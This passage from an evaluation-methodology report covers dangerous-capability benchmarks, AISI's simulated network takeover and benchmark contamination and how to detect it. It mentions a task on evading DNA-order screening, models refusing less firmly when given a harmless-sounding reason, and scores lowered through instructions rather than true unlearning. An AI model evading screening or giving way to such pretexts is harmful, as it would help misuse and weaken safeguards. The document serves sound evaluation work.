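Defenders of automated testing can reply that all these limits come from asking questions, and that software can also grade a long piece of work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes SecureBio's agentic biology tasks, in which the agent has tools such as a programming environment and, for some tasks, web search. Software then checks the agent's submission against fixed criteria and gives partial credit.

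The benchmark has three tasks. The first is to design pieces of DNA that a laboratory could join into a longer sequence, and the second is to write the program for a robot that joins them. The third tests whether an agent could get around the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders.

Biologists with doctorates or similar industry experience, and at least two years of programming experience, spent 175 hours on the same tasks. They averaged between 20% and 33%, and every model that gave answers beat the median expert. Models did worst on the task about suppliers' checks, for which no published method exists. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78% on that task, and 94% and 100% on the other two. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models have a strong grasp of established methods but are weaker at solving new problems.

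The comparison with experts probably makes the models look better than they are. Liu and colleagues point out that a biologist would normally do some of this work by hand or with a dedicated design tool, but the test had the experts write code. Several of their submissions contained coding errors.

Liu and colleagues also tested the robot task in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote programs for three runs, and all three produced the expected DNA. Its success rate was higher than in the simulation, even though laboratory work normally adds problems. Liu and colleagues suspect the model did better because an assistant tried to run each program and sent any error message back to the model, which usually fixed the fault on the first attempt. In the simulation, the model could have checked its own work but did not always do so thoroughly.

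This illustrates the repair term in the formula above. A test that stops at the first submission can understate what a model achieves when someone tells it what went wrong. The laboratory check was also an easy case, since it used a commercial kit with the maker's instructions and test materials, and a person set up the robot and told the model where everything was.

The tasks in ABC-Bench represent separate steps on a possible route to harm. They don't cover every step, and an agent never has to use the result of one task in the next. Liu and colleagues think the most important limitation is that an agent can largely complete the tasks by writing code.

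LABBench2 has a similar set of whole tasks, but only 14 of them. In each, a model designs a complete DNA-cloning experiment, and software checks both the parts and the final product. With a success rate of 50% on 14 independent tasks, the standard error is about 13 percentage points. Long tasks take more effort to build, so evaluators who want to test depth often have to accept less precise scores.

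No test of this kind measures the physical work. Ho and Berg say sceptics stress two barriers that existing evaluations hardly measure, hands-on skill and access to a suitable laboratory. They think sceptics may overstate the importance of hands-on skill, because virologists discussing the risks don't treat it as much more important than other obstacles. They also note that quite a lot of people can already use such laboratories.

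### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Cybersecurity is better suited to automated testing of whole tasks, because an attack on a computer network takes place almost entirely on computers. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which an agent has to explore and then take over. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The software groups the steps into nine milestones and tracks the agent's progress through them, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

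AISI built a simulated attack because even its expert-level security puzzles test skills in isolation. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded on 73% of attempts at the expert-level puzzles. It was also the first model to complete the whole simulated attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

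Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Three of Mythos Preview's ten attempts completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can finish an attack needs the number of completed attempts as well as the average.

If all the steps are equally hard and independent, completing 32 steps in 3 out of 10 attempts corresponds to a success rate of about 96% per step. That is far above 73%, partly because many of the steps are presumably easier than the expert puzzles. An agent can also retry a failed step. Multiplying puzzle scores together would therefore have badly underestimated the model.

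AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Under the same assumptions, going from 3 to 6 completions requires the success rate per step to rise from 96% to 98%. But with only ten attempts each, the difference in completions could easily be due to chance.

These two models also did almost perfectly on the longest tasks in AISI's set of narrower security problems. In this case, skill at separate problems and success at the whole attack rose together. The scores on the separate problems showed little about the remaining differences between the models, because both were close to the maximum.

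If an agent fails early in a long chain of steps, the evaluator learns nothing about how it would have handled the later ones. The first version of Mythos Preview failed AISI's second simulation, which involves industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office network before reaching the industrial part. AISI therefore did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. In an earlier simulation, AISI tested stages of the attack in isolation, which avoids this problem but does not show whether the model can join them together.

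The result also depends on how much text the model may read and write during an attempt. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (small pieces of text), and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. A model that fails might therefore have succeeded with a higher limit.

Other features make the simulation easier than a real attack. The agent starts with access to the network, nobody defends the network, and the agent isn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but that the test can't show whether it could attack well-defended ones. AISI plans to add active defences to future tests, which would close part of this gap while keeping the scoring automatic.

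### What experts learned in 22 hours of conversation

Every test described so far uses a task set in advance. SecureBio also had three of its scientists talk freely with two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for about 22 hours in total. The scientists had doctorates and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience.

In one exchange, the model misread a scientific paper and cited it for claims that did not follow from it. When the scientist asked more about the subject, the model reinforced its false conclusion, and it continued until the scientist pointed out the error. A benchmark with a fixed question would probably have recorded one wrong answer. The follow-up questions showed that asking for more detail, as a beginner might, would not have exposed the mistake.

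In other conversations, the models acknowledged the limits of their knowledge. They declined to guess at names and papers, and described one protocol as a reasonable starting point rather than the only correct one. SecureBio had not seen this in earlier models such as o3. A benchmark that marks answers only as right or wrong gives no credit for such warnings, although they could keep a user from relying on a bad answer.

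The scientists also used material that no model was likely to have seen. They gave one version a set of samples and a research aim, and it proposed experiments that largely matched an unpublished study already done with those samples. It also correctly interpreted two figures from the study. This is better evidence that the model can apply knowledge to an unfamiliar case than a correct answer about a published experiment, because it could hardly have memorised the result. However, planning a study is much easier than carrying it out.

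In conversations with the scientists, the models tended to discuss concepts but withhold practical details, which SecureBio thinks would make them less helpful to novices. An experienced person could fill in those details and might still benefit from being pointed in the right direction. In some cases, the models refused less firmly when given a harmless-sounding reason for a request.

These findings are much less precise than a benchmark score. One misread paper doesn't show how often the model misreads papers, and a different scientist might never have come across the error. The model's refusals made it hard to find the limits of its knowledge in two of the three scientists' specialities. The scientists also knew enough to ask good questions and recognise wrong answers, so their experience doesn't show what would happen to a beginner.

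Evaluators can turn some of what experts find into automated tests. They could give a model many papers that are easy to misread, ask about each one, follow every wrong answer with a request for more detail, and use software to count how often the model corrects itself. This would turn the scientist's single observation into a rate that evaluators could compare across models, but it took a conversation to show that the follow-up question was useful.

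## How leaked questions distort scores

SecureBio's scientists could be fairly sure that GPT-5.5 had not memorised the study they asked about, because nobody had published it. Evaluators who use a public benchmark can't be sure of this. The model's training data may have included the questions, their answers or close copies, which evaluators call contamination. The model can then score well from memory. A model with web search can also find the answers online during the test. Either kind of leak usually makes a model look more capable than it is.

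### Degrees of contamination

A benchmark might include the question "At what temperature should you add the yoghurt culture: 5, 25, 45 or 85 °C?", with 45 °C as the correct answer. The question could have appeared in a model's training data in several ways.

| What was in the training data | Example | What the model can gain |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | A list of cookery questions without answers | Familiar wording, but little help with the answer |
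| The question with its answer | The benchmark file, including the key | The answer itself |
| A paraphrase | "How warm should the milk be for the culture? About 45 °C." | The answer, if the model connects the two wordings |
| A discussion of the item | A forum post arguing that 25 °C should count too | A strong hint |
| Practice in the same format | Thousands of other four-option cookery questions | Skill at this type of question |

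*NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) distinguishes three kinds of contamination, in which the leaked material is the instructions given to the people who labelled a dataset, the raw text behind the items, or the labels (the answers). It treats leaked test answers as the most harmful because they completely invalidate the experiment.

Practice on questions in the same format as the test is a borderline case of leakage. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4's training included data from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 states that the model trained on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, an abstract reasoning test that the organisers score on private puzzles. Opus 4.6 got 94% on that test and 69% on its successor, ARC-AGI-2, for which it had no specific training. ARC-AGI-2 is also harder, so the gap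 doesn't show how much the practice helped. Practice may make a model better at reasoning in general, but if it only helps with one style of puzzle, the score overstates the model's ability.

### How an item reaches the training data

Researchers usually post a new benchmark on a hosting site such as GitHub or Hugging Face and print a few sample questions in their paper. Other people copy the files into their own projects, quote questions in articles and publish the answers that various models gave. AI developers' web crawlers collect these pages. Filters remove the copies they detect, and models train on the rest. Models memorise more of the text that is repeated often in their training data, so extra copies make the problem worse. *WinoWhat* (2025), a study of a common-sense test, cites earlier research showing this effect of repetition and adds that larger models memorise more.

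Filters can miss benchmark questions in training data. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that after the company removed documents matching benchmark questions, the data still contained rephrased questions from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. It also contained official solutions and answers written by AI models.

Anthropic had noticed that the model sometimes gave the correct AIME answer after incorrect working. In one example, its calculation ended with 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, but it answered 237, the correct answer to the original problem. Opus 4.6 later scored 99.8% on the 2025 AIME, and Anthropic warns that contamination may have inflated the result.

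Web pages are only one source of training data. Anthropic's other listed sources for Opus 4.6 include contractors and users who have agreed to share their conversations. An evaluator who pastes benchmark questions into a chatbot with data sharing switched on could therefore add them to a later model's training data.

Some answers are public before the benchmark exists because researchers built the items from old exam papers, scientific articles or published computer code. A common question can also appear on the web by coincidence. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) searched four large public text collections for items from 82 datasets. It notes that short texts may occur naturally, so a match doesn't prove that anyone copied the benchmark. Its search for exact matches also misses items with small changes in wording.

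Contamination varies between benchmarks. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) compared about 44,000 benchmark questions with a body of training text. Most had no significant overlap, but some overlapped heavily, mainly those from three benchmarks, including MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The comparison looked for the longest identical stretch of text, so it would have missed paraphrased questions.

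### How much leaks raise a score

Suppose that a share $L$ of the items has leaked, that the model's true accuracy is $t$ and that it gets a share $m$ of the leaked items right. Its observed score is

$$s = (1-L)\,t + L\,m.$$

With 20% of the items leaked, a true accuracy of 50% and 95% accuracy on the leaked items, this gives

$$0.8 \times 0.50 + 0.2 \times 0.95 = 0.40 + 0.19 = 0.59.$$

On a test of 100 questions, the model gets 40 of the 80 unleaked questions right and 19 of the 20 leaked ones, for a score of 59%. Subtracting the true accuracy from the observed score gives the inflation:

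$$s - t = L\,(m - t).$$

Leaks therefore help weak models most, because a strong model would have got most of the leaked questions right anyway. With the same leaked share and the same 95% accuracy on leaked items, the results are:

| True accuracy | Observed score | Inflation in points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 15 |
| 50% | 59% | 9 |
| 80% | 83% | 3 |
| 90% | 91% | 1 |

The true gap between the first and third models is 60 points, but the test shows only 48. Leaks can also create a difference where none exists. If a developer trained one model before the benchmark came out and another after it, and both had a true accuracy of 50%, the older model would score 50% and the newer one 59%, which would look like progress.

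Leaked questions can make a model look more dangerous than it is, which can cause problems even though it may seem safer than the opposite error. A developer might withhold a useful model because of a false alarm. Evaluators who know that a benchmark has leaked might also start to dismiss high scores, including accurate ones.

Anyone who knows $L$ and $m$ can work backwards to the true accuracy:

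$$t = \frac{s - L\,m}{1 - L}.$$

The leaked share is usually hard to determine. If an evaluator sees a score of 59% and knows only that between 10% and 30% of the items leaked, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 44% to 55%. The formula also assumes that the leaked items are as hard as the others, which may be false if, for example, the best-known questions are also the easiest.

### Leaked solutions in SWE-bench Verified

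SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, had a role in safety decisions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the ability to do software engineering without human help was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy in its policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework. The benchmark has 500 tasks from 12 open-source projects. In each task, the model must fix a real fault in a program, and hidden tests check the fix. Human programmers had already published solutions to all 500.

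OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives flawed tests and leaked solutions as the reasons.

For the first, the company audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution, such as a function name missing from the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. Another 5.1% had other faults.

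The audit concentrated on tasks likely to be faulty, so 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark. Even so, the 82 faulty tasks it found are 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model without leaked information that solved everything except those 82 would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so the slow progress that OpenAI had noticed might have been due to faulty tasks rather than the models' limits.

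To look for leaks, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the official solution to each task and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns, trying to draw out details they could only have memorized. A grading model judged how much they revealed, and another model checked whether GPT-5 had given the details away. All three tested models reproduced parts of some tasks or solutions.

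The published examples differ in strength. Gemini received only a task's identification number and recited details of the task and its solution. GPT-5.2 received a hint that nearly described the fix, so a good programmer might have guessed much of the answer. However, the model also added a condition that the hint didn't contain.

Leaks also helped models pass faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the task description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included the software version in which the real programmers had introduced it. On a 500-task benchmark, 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points.

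On the faulty tasks, a capable model without leaked information would therefore score too low, while one that remembered the solutions could score too high. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it during training. OpenAI did not report what share of the 500 tasks each model had seen, so nobody can use the formula to calculate a corrected score. The company moved to SWE-bench Pro, where the same probing found fewer leaks and no complete solution, but it later found faulty tasks in that benchmark too.

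### Answers found during the test

*Search-Time Data Contamination*, by Han, Mankikar and colleagues, describes how an agent that searches the web during a test may find a page with the question, or a near-copy, and its answer. This search-time leakage does not depend on what the model learned in training, so it can affect a model that finished training before the benchmark existed. It can get worse whenever someone posts another copy. Turning off web search stops it, but the model can still use answers it has memorised.

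In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured such leaks on six medical benchmarks. Most of their results come from Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose searches and page visits they could record in full. They distinguished three degrees of leakage: search results that pointed to a benchmark or exam site, pages that contained the question or its source but not the answer, and pages that contained both the question and the answer.

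On MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, the agent found leaked answers to 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24%. It got about 95% of those right, compared with about 85% of the rest. By the formula, the leaks added roughly 2.5 points to its score. They may have added more, because the agent probably searched longest on questions it found hard. If so, it would have scored below 85% on the leaked questions without the leaks.

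Finding a question without its answer did not reliably help the agent. On MedMCQA, it got only 62% right when it had found the question or its source but not the answer. Those may have been the hardest questions, so this doesn't show that seeing the question lowered the agent's accuracy. A leaked answer could also briefly mislead the agent when a website listed the options in a different order, because the answer's letter no longer matched the one in the benchmark.

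Wang and colleagues report that search-time leakage raised scores by up to 4%. That figure comes from 149 biology, chemistry and medicine questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8% on all 149 and 20.8% on those where its searches had not led towards a benchmark site. It found the actual answer to only three questions. If it would otherwise have got all three wrong, those leaks added 2 points. The rest of the gap may be because one group had easier questions than the other.

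A high rate of leakage can also have little effect on scores. For 60 of 100 questions checked from MedQA, another medical benchmark, Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer. It scored 97% without web search and 99% with it, so the leaked answers could add little to its score.

Anthropic has published a correction to a score on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 hard questions that agents answer by searching the web. In March 2026, an improved check showed that a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents had reached 11 answers by unintended means. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The agents still got eight of the 11 right, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

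The formula gives the same result. The newly found leaks affected 11 questions, or 0.87% of the benchmark. Without the leaks, accuracy on those questions fell from 100% to 73%, which lowered the overall score by 0.24 points. Marking all 11 as wrong would have lowered it by 0.87 points and underestimated the agents. Anthropic did mark such cases as wrong for Opus 4.6 working as a single agent, and three newly found cases lowered its score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

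Anthropic also re-ran 11 flagged questions for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, and only five stayed correct. This is consistent with weaker models gaining more from leaks, though 11 questions are too few to establish it. The corrections cover only the cases that the improved check added, not any leaks that both checks missed.

Such leaks can happen when people copy answers onto the web. A capable agent may also recognise that a question comes from a test and search for the test.

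### Evidence on harmful-capability benchmarks

There is little direct public evidence about leaks from benchmarks of harmful capabilities. The audits above cover programming, general web research and medicine. The biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam come closest, but its organisers excluded weapons-related questions.

WMDP's questions and answers are likely to leak into training data because they have been public since 2024, their format is easy to copy, and researchers who work on unlearning use the benchmark regularly. But this doesn't show that a particular model has memorised them.

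A score can set a rough upper limit on how much memorisation is possible. Nova Premier scored 66% on the chemistry questions. Suppose that it answered 95% of any memorised questions correctly and did no better than guessing on the rest. The memorised share $L$ would then satisfy

$$0.95\,L + 0.25\,(1-L) = 0.66, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L \approx 0.59.$$

Under these assumptions, the model can have memorised at most about 59% of the questions. The real share is probably far smaller, because a model trained on a lot of chemistry text can answer many of them from general knowledge of the subject. But the calculation can't rule out that enough questions leaked to distort the score.

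It is also hard to tell whether a model answered correctly because it was trained on the leaked question or because it knows the subject. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, notes that the knowledge WMDP tests overlaps substantially with ordinary training data. A correct answer may therefore come from a textbook, a scientific paper or the benchmark itself, and the score is the same in each case.

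### When the memorised answer is hazardous

A model that has memorised the answer to a hazardous question could pass that answer on to someone, so it may seem strange to call its score inflated.

Evaluators normally use a benchmark score to estimate how much a model knows about a whole field from a sample of questions. This works only if the model is no more likely to know the sampled facts than other facts of the same kind. If the questions leak and the model learns those facts from the benchmark, the score still accurately counts how many of them it knows, but it overestimates the model's knowledge of the field.

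Suppose a field has 10,000 relevant facts and a model knows half of them. A benchmark asks about 100 of the facts, so without leaks the model would score about 50%. If 20 of the questions leak and the model gets 19 of those right instead of 10, it has learned nine new facts. Its score rises to 59%, but its knowledge of the field rises only from 50% to 50.09%. The model would be hardly more useful to someone who needed a fact that was not on the test.

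This matters even more for WMDP, whose questions stand in for the hazardous knowledge that Li and colleagues left out. Knowing the answer to one of them should do little harm by itself, but a model that knows it probably also knows related, more dangerous things. If the model memorised the benchmark, a correct answer is no longer evidence of that more dangerous knowledge.

Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen give an extreme example. An evaluator can get a score of 100% by putting the right answers in the prompt, but that score doesn't measure how well the model would answer questions it hasn't seen.

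The argument does not apply when a model has read the source of a question instead of the question itself. A model that learned from a virology textbook would know the fact in the question and much of the rest of the book, so its score and its knowledge of the field would rise together. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* counts such raw text as a form of contamination, which makes sense for a test of reasoning about unfamiliar material. In a test of hazardous knowledge, discarding those correct answers would hide some of the knowledge the evaluator wants to find.

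Search-time leakage raises the same issue. Valyu Deep Research, another agent that Wang and colleagues tested, visited no pages that gave away the MedQA answers, possibly because it searches selected sources such as the medical database PubMed. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from articles in that database, the leakage rate was 78%. A human researcher would also look for the right article, and an agent that can find it could help with other questions too, whereas finding an answer key helps only with the questions in the key.

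A model might also have memorised that the answer is "C" without having learned the fact. To check for this, evaluators can reorder the options or ask for the answer in words. If the model then gets it wrong, even the claim that it knows the fact was mistaken.

Finally, a single memorised item, such as a complete set of instructions for a weapon, can be dangerous on its own. The evaluator then wants to know whether the model will produce that text, and doesn't need to generalise from it to a whole field. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen say such content needs a separate test. Their institute asks the model directly for the unwanted content and checks whether the reply is helpful and substantive.

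### When training or instructions lower the score

Scores can also be too low if a developer has trained a model to do badly on questions that resemble the benchmark. WMDP is especially prone to this because researchers also use it to measure unlearning, where a lower score counts as success. A low score can mean that the model has lost the knowledge or that it has stopped using it on this kind of question.

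*Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023) shows that the second explanation is possible. The researchers instructed SciGuard, a safety system built around GPT-4, to pick a random answer to any WMDP chemistry question that might involve harmful information or hazardous substances. Accuracy fell from 69% to 43%. On 200 MMLU questions, accuracy was 85.5% with SciGuard and 83.5% without it.

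The arithmetic shows how little has to change for this to happen. If the system guessed on a share $b$ of the questions, and those were as hard as the others, then

$$0.69\,(1-b) + 0.25\,b = 0.43, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b \approx 0.59.$$

Guessing on about three-fifths of the questions would account for the whole drop. GPT-4 still had all its chemistry knowledge, and anyone using it without SciGuard could get at that knowledge. The paper interprets the lower score as stronger resistance to misuse, which is reasonable if people can use the model only through SciGuard. But although nothing was unlearned, the scores fell on WMDP and stayed the same elsewhere, which is the pattern unlearning researchers look for.

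*ICCU* uses the word "unlearning" for a method based on refusal rules in the model's context, the text it receives along with a question. The paper describes WMDP as a measure of whether developers can prevent a model from disclosing dangerous information, which is a different aim from removing the information. If the protection depends on text in the context, running the model without that text removes the protection.

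The difference matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can change its instructions or train it further. If a low WMDP score depends on the model's instructions or training, a determined user could undo their effect, so the score would give the developer false reassurance.

Li and colleagues' method changes the model itself. Because accuracy also fell on the questions they had kept private, the method probably does more than suppress answers to the published ones. But the private questions were also multiple-choice, so the result can't show whether the model would still reveal the knowledge in an ordinary conversation.

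Evaluators can test this by asking for the same knowledge in free text, or by asking for related facts that no WMDP question covers. They can also briefly train the altered model on harmless text and repeat the benchmark. Harmless text cannot teach it the missing facts, so if its old score returns, the model probably still had the knowledge.

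## Detecting leakage and keeping questions private

To correct a score for leaks, evaluators need to estimate how many items leaked. For most models, only the developer can inspect the training data, so everyone else has to infer leakage from what is on the web or from how the model behaves.

### Searching for copies

A developer can look for copies by breaking each item into overlapping runs of, say, ten words, searching the training text for each run, and flagging items with enough matches. Short runs also match ordinary phrases, while long runs miss a copy with one word changed. No run length catches a good paraphrase. For example, "At what temperature should you add the yoghurt culture?" and "How warm should the milk be for the culture?" have no two consecutive words in common.

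*LessLeak-Bench* (2025) measured how much of 83 software-engineering benchmarks had leaked into training data. On average, 4.8% of the items in the Python benchmarks had leaked, but a few benchmarks had much higher rates, so the average is a poor guide to any particular one.

A match also doesn't show that the copy raised the model's score. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a set of English-French language models, examines this for HellaSwag, a test in which models choose how a passage continues. OLMo-2-1B, a small model with public training data, scored 4.3 points higher on items that appeared word for word in that data. But many HellaSwag passages come from the how-to site WikiHow, and the paper leaves open whether some models are better at those. It also reports that some filters meant to select high-quality training text increased the share of leaked items, presumably because test questions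 resemble the educational writing that such filters tend to select.

Balepur and colleagues search the web instead of the training data. Their tool sends a question and its correct answer to Google, and GPT-5 then checks whether any result contains the item in the same or nearly the same words. Pages that only explain the underlying fact don't count. When the tool reported a copy, human checkers agreed 86% of the time, but its other accuracy figures imply that it missed more than four in ten of the copies the checkers found, so the true share of TruthfulQA online is probably higher than the 47% it reported. This check is unsuitable for private hazardous questions, because every search reveals the question and its answer to the search company.

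### Canary strings

A canary string is a long random marker that a benchmark's authors put in every file. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes two uses for it. Developers can drop any web page that contains the string before training, and outsiders can test a finished model for signs of leakage. An evaluator gives the model the first half of the string and asks for the rest. A string of 32 random hexadecimal characters has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a model that completes it has almost certainly seen it.

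The filtering works only if developers do it and every copy keeps the marker. Someone who quotes three questions in a blog post will probably leave the marker out. The completion test can also give false positives and false negatives. A model may have learned the string from a page that discusses canaries but contains no questions, and a model trained on the whole benchmark may have memorised the answers but not the string.

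### Testing for memorised wording

Evaluators can test for memorised questions in a similar way. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* gives an example from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One problem contains the sentence "Jerica is twice Louis' age." If a model is given only "Jerica is" and produces the rest, it has very likely seen the problem. Completing a sentence with a predictable ending, such as "Heat the milk until it steams," is weaker evidence.

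A model may remember a question without being able to recite it, so other tests look for a preference. *LastingBench* (2025) describes one called PaCoST, which works as follows:

1. The evaluator writes a counterpart to each benchmark question, with similar content in different words.
2. The software measures how confident the model is in its answer to each version.
3. A statistical test checks whether confidence is systematically higher on the originals.

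If a model were equally likely to be more confident on either version of a question, it would be more confident on the original in at least 60 of 100 pairs only about 3% of the time. But the counterparts have to be as clear as the originals. If they are clumsier, a model that wasn't trained on the benchmark will also be more confident on the originals.

Another test for leakage uses the order of the questions. The evaluator computes the probability the model assigns to the benchmark file in its published order, then in each of 99 random orders. If the published order is arbitrary and the model hasn't seen the file, that order has only a 1% chance of being the most probable. The test can give a false alarm if the questions were sorted by topic, since a sorted file is more predictable, and it can miss leakage if the model saw the questions scattered across many pages. It also requires the probabilities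 the model assigns to text, which developers of closed models often don't provide.

### How reliable the tests are

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three statistical methods for detecting leakage on 25 models. LLM Dataset Inference compares how well a model predicts the benchmark's text with how well it predicts similar text known to be absent from its training data. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference uses a language model to write the comparison text. CoDeC shows the model one benchmark item as an example before testing it on another. The example normally increases the model's confidence on the second item, but the increase is smaller, or confidence even falls, if the model was trained on the benchmark.

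In one experiment, Zarzecki and colleagues applied the methods to four sizes of the open model Pythia and four collections of text. Each collection had a part used in training and a part held back, so the model had seen the text in 16 of the 32 cases. They used only 2,000 documents from each set to imitate the size of a benchmark.

| Method | Correct out of 32 | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 28 | Missed one collection at all four model sizes |
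| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 12 | Too little text to produce a realistic comparison set |
| CoDeC | 16 | Reported exposure in every case |

Random guessing would get about 16 right. LLM Dataset Inference did well here because the held-back text closely resembled the training text. Elsewhere in the study, it raised false alarms when the two sets of text differed for reasons unrelated to training. Across all 335 evaluations, the methods were right in 201, or 60%. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that such tests can't yet replace openness about a model's training data.

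A test that finds no evidence of leakage may simply have been too weak to detect it. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the smallest leaked share that a test can reliably find. Suppose that the test gives each item a score for how familiar it seems, and let $e$ be the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation among unseen items. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a leak, the smallest detectable share of a benchmark with $m$ items is about

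$$L_{\min} \approx \frac{2.486}{e\sqrt{m}}.$$

The table applies the formula to three sizes of benchmark, assuming that there are plenty of unseen items for comparison.

| Number of items | Weak signal ($e$ = 0.5) | Strong signal ($e$ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 25% |
| 322 (Virology Capabilities Test) | 28% | 14% |
| 1,273 (WMDP biology) | 14% | 7% |

With the weak signal, a leak of 14% of WMDP's biology questions would be at the limit of detection. By the earlier inflation formula, it would add about 6 points to the score of a model with a true accuracy of 50% if the model got 95% of the leaked questions right. The table is only a rough guide, because when Shihab and colleagues used its formula to choose sample sizes, the results missed their target in all nine settings that met the study's validity checks. The researchers recommend simulating the planned test instead.

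They also leaked questions on purpose by training a small model on 200 items from a reading test, with four copies of each, and repeated the experiment with different kinds of copy. Exact copies left the clearest traces, followed by paraphrases and then by copies with the words in a different order. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, describes the same weakness in Min-K% Prob, a method that uses the probabilities a model assigns to the least likely words in a text. The model in the experiment had only 160 million parameters, so the traces in a frontier model could be stronger or weaker.

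Leakage is even harder to detect in models that reason before they answer. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that if a model sees benchmark questions while its developer is turning it into a reasoning model, later reinforcement learning (training by reward) hides the traces. It also reports that existing methods find hardly any evidence when an advanced reasoning model trains on the questions together with worked reasoning. Evaluators usually have only the questions and answers, not the reasoning text the model trained on. The leading models of 2026 reason before they answer, so a clean result for one of them is weak evidence that it has not seen the questions.

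One defence against leakage works on any model that answers questions, but benchmark authors have to build it in before they publish. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* mentions benchmarks whose authors prepare several acceptable answers to each question and put only one in the key. A question might ask for the temperature at which the yoghurt culture goes in, plus either one or two degrees, with a coin flip deciding which answer is in the key. A model that answers every such question correctly, but hasn't seen the key, will match it only about half the time. On 100 questions, it would score 65 or more about 0.2% of the time, so a score of 80 would be strong evidence of a leak. The test is less precise, though, because the coin flips add chance to the score.

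### Comparing a benchmark with a new twin

Evaluators can also write a second benchmark that is as similar as possible to the first and see whether scores fall. In the best-known example, GSM1k (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI had people write about 1,200 new problems to match GSM8K in difficulty and number of steps. Some families of models scored up to about 8 points lower on the new problems, but many leading models did about as well on both sets. Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorisation explains part of the difference.

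Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 70% on a public biology benchmark and 55% on a private twin. If leaks explain the whole gap and the model gets 95% of leaked questions right, the leaked share is

$$L = \frac{0.70 - 0.55}{0.95 - 0.55} = 0.375.$$

Before accepting that more than a third of the questions leaked, an evaluator should check whether chance could explain the gap.

| Questions in each set | 95% confidence interval for the 15-point gap |
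|---|---|
| 50 | −4 to 34 points |
| 100 | 2 to 28 points |
| 400 | 8 to 22 points |

With 50 questions in each set, the two could be equally hard for the model. Even a gap too large for chance can have causes other than leakage:

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| The twin's questions are harder | Have the same group of people answer both sets |
| The twin has more wrong keys or a stricter rubric | Have experts review both sets under the same rules |
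| The public set has more shortcuts | Run the choices-only test on both |
| The sets cover different subjects | Compare scores subject by subject |
| Web access, refusals or settings differed | Run both sets again under the same conditions |

Another check is to test an older model that finished training before the public set appeared, because leaks can't explain any gap in its scores. Suppose it scores 50% on the public set and 42% on the twin. The twin then seems to be about 8 points harder, so leakage could explain the other 7 points of the newer model's 15-point gap. This assumes that the extra difficulty affects both models equally, and with only 100 questions in each set, chance could easily produce a difference of 7 points. An easier twin can also hide a leak, because a model that has memorised the public answers could score the same on both sets.

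### Preventing leaks

Because detection is so uncertain, many evaluators try to prevent leaks. The simplest way is to hold out a set of questions and never publish it. But to test a closed model, an evaluator has to send the questions to the developer's servers, where the company could store them. A held-out set therefore stays private only if the developer agrees not to keep the questions or train on them.

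Keeping questions private also can't stop a developer from testing several versions of a model and reporting only the best score. Suppose ten versions each have a true accuracy of 50%, and a developer tests them all on the same 100 private questions. The best score will be about 58% on average, even if no questions have leaked (assuming the versions' errors are independent). *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that companies have sometimes tested several variants to do well on general benchmarks, and warns that similar problems could arise in safety testing.

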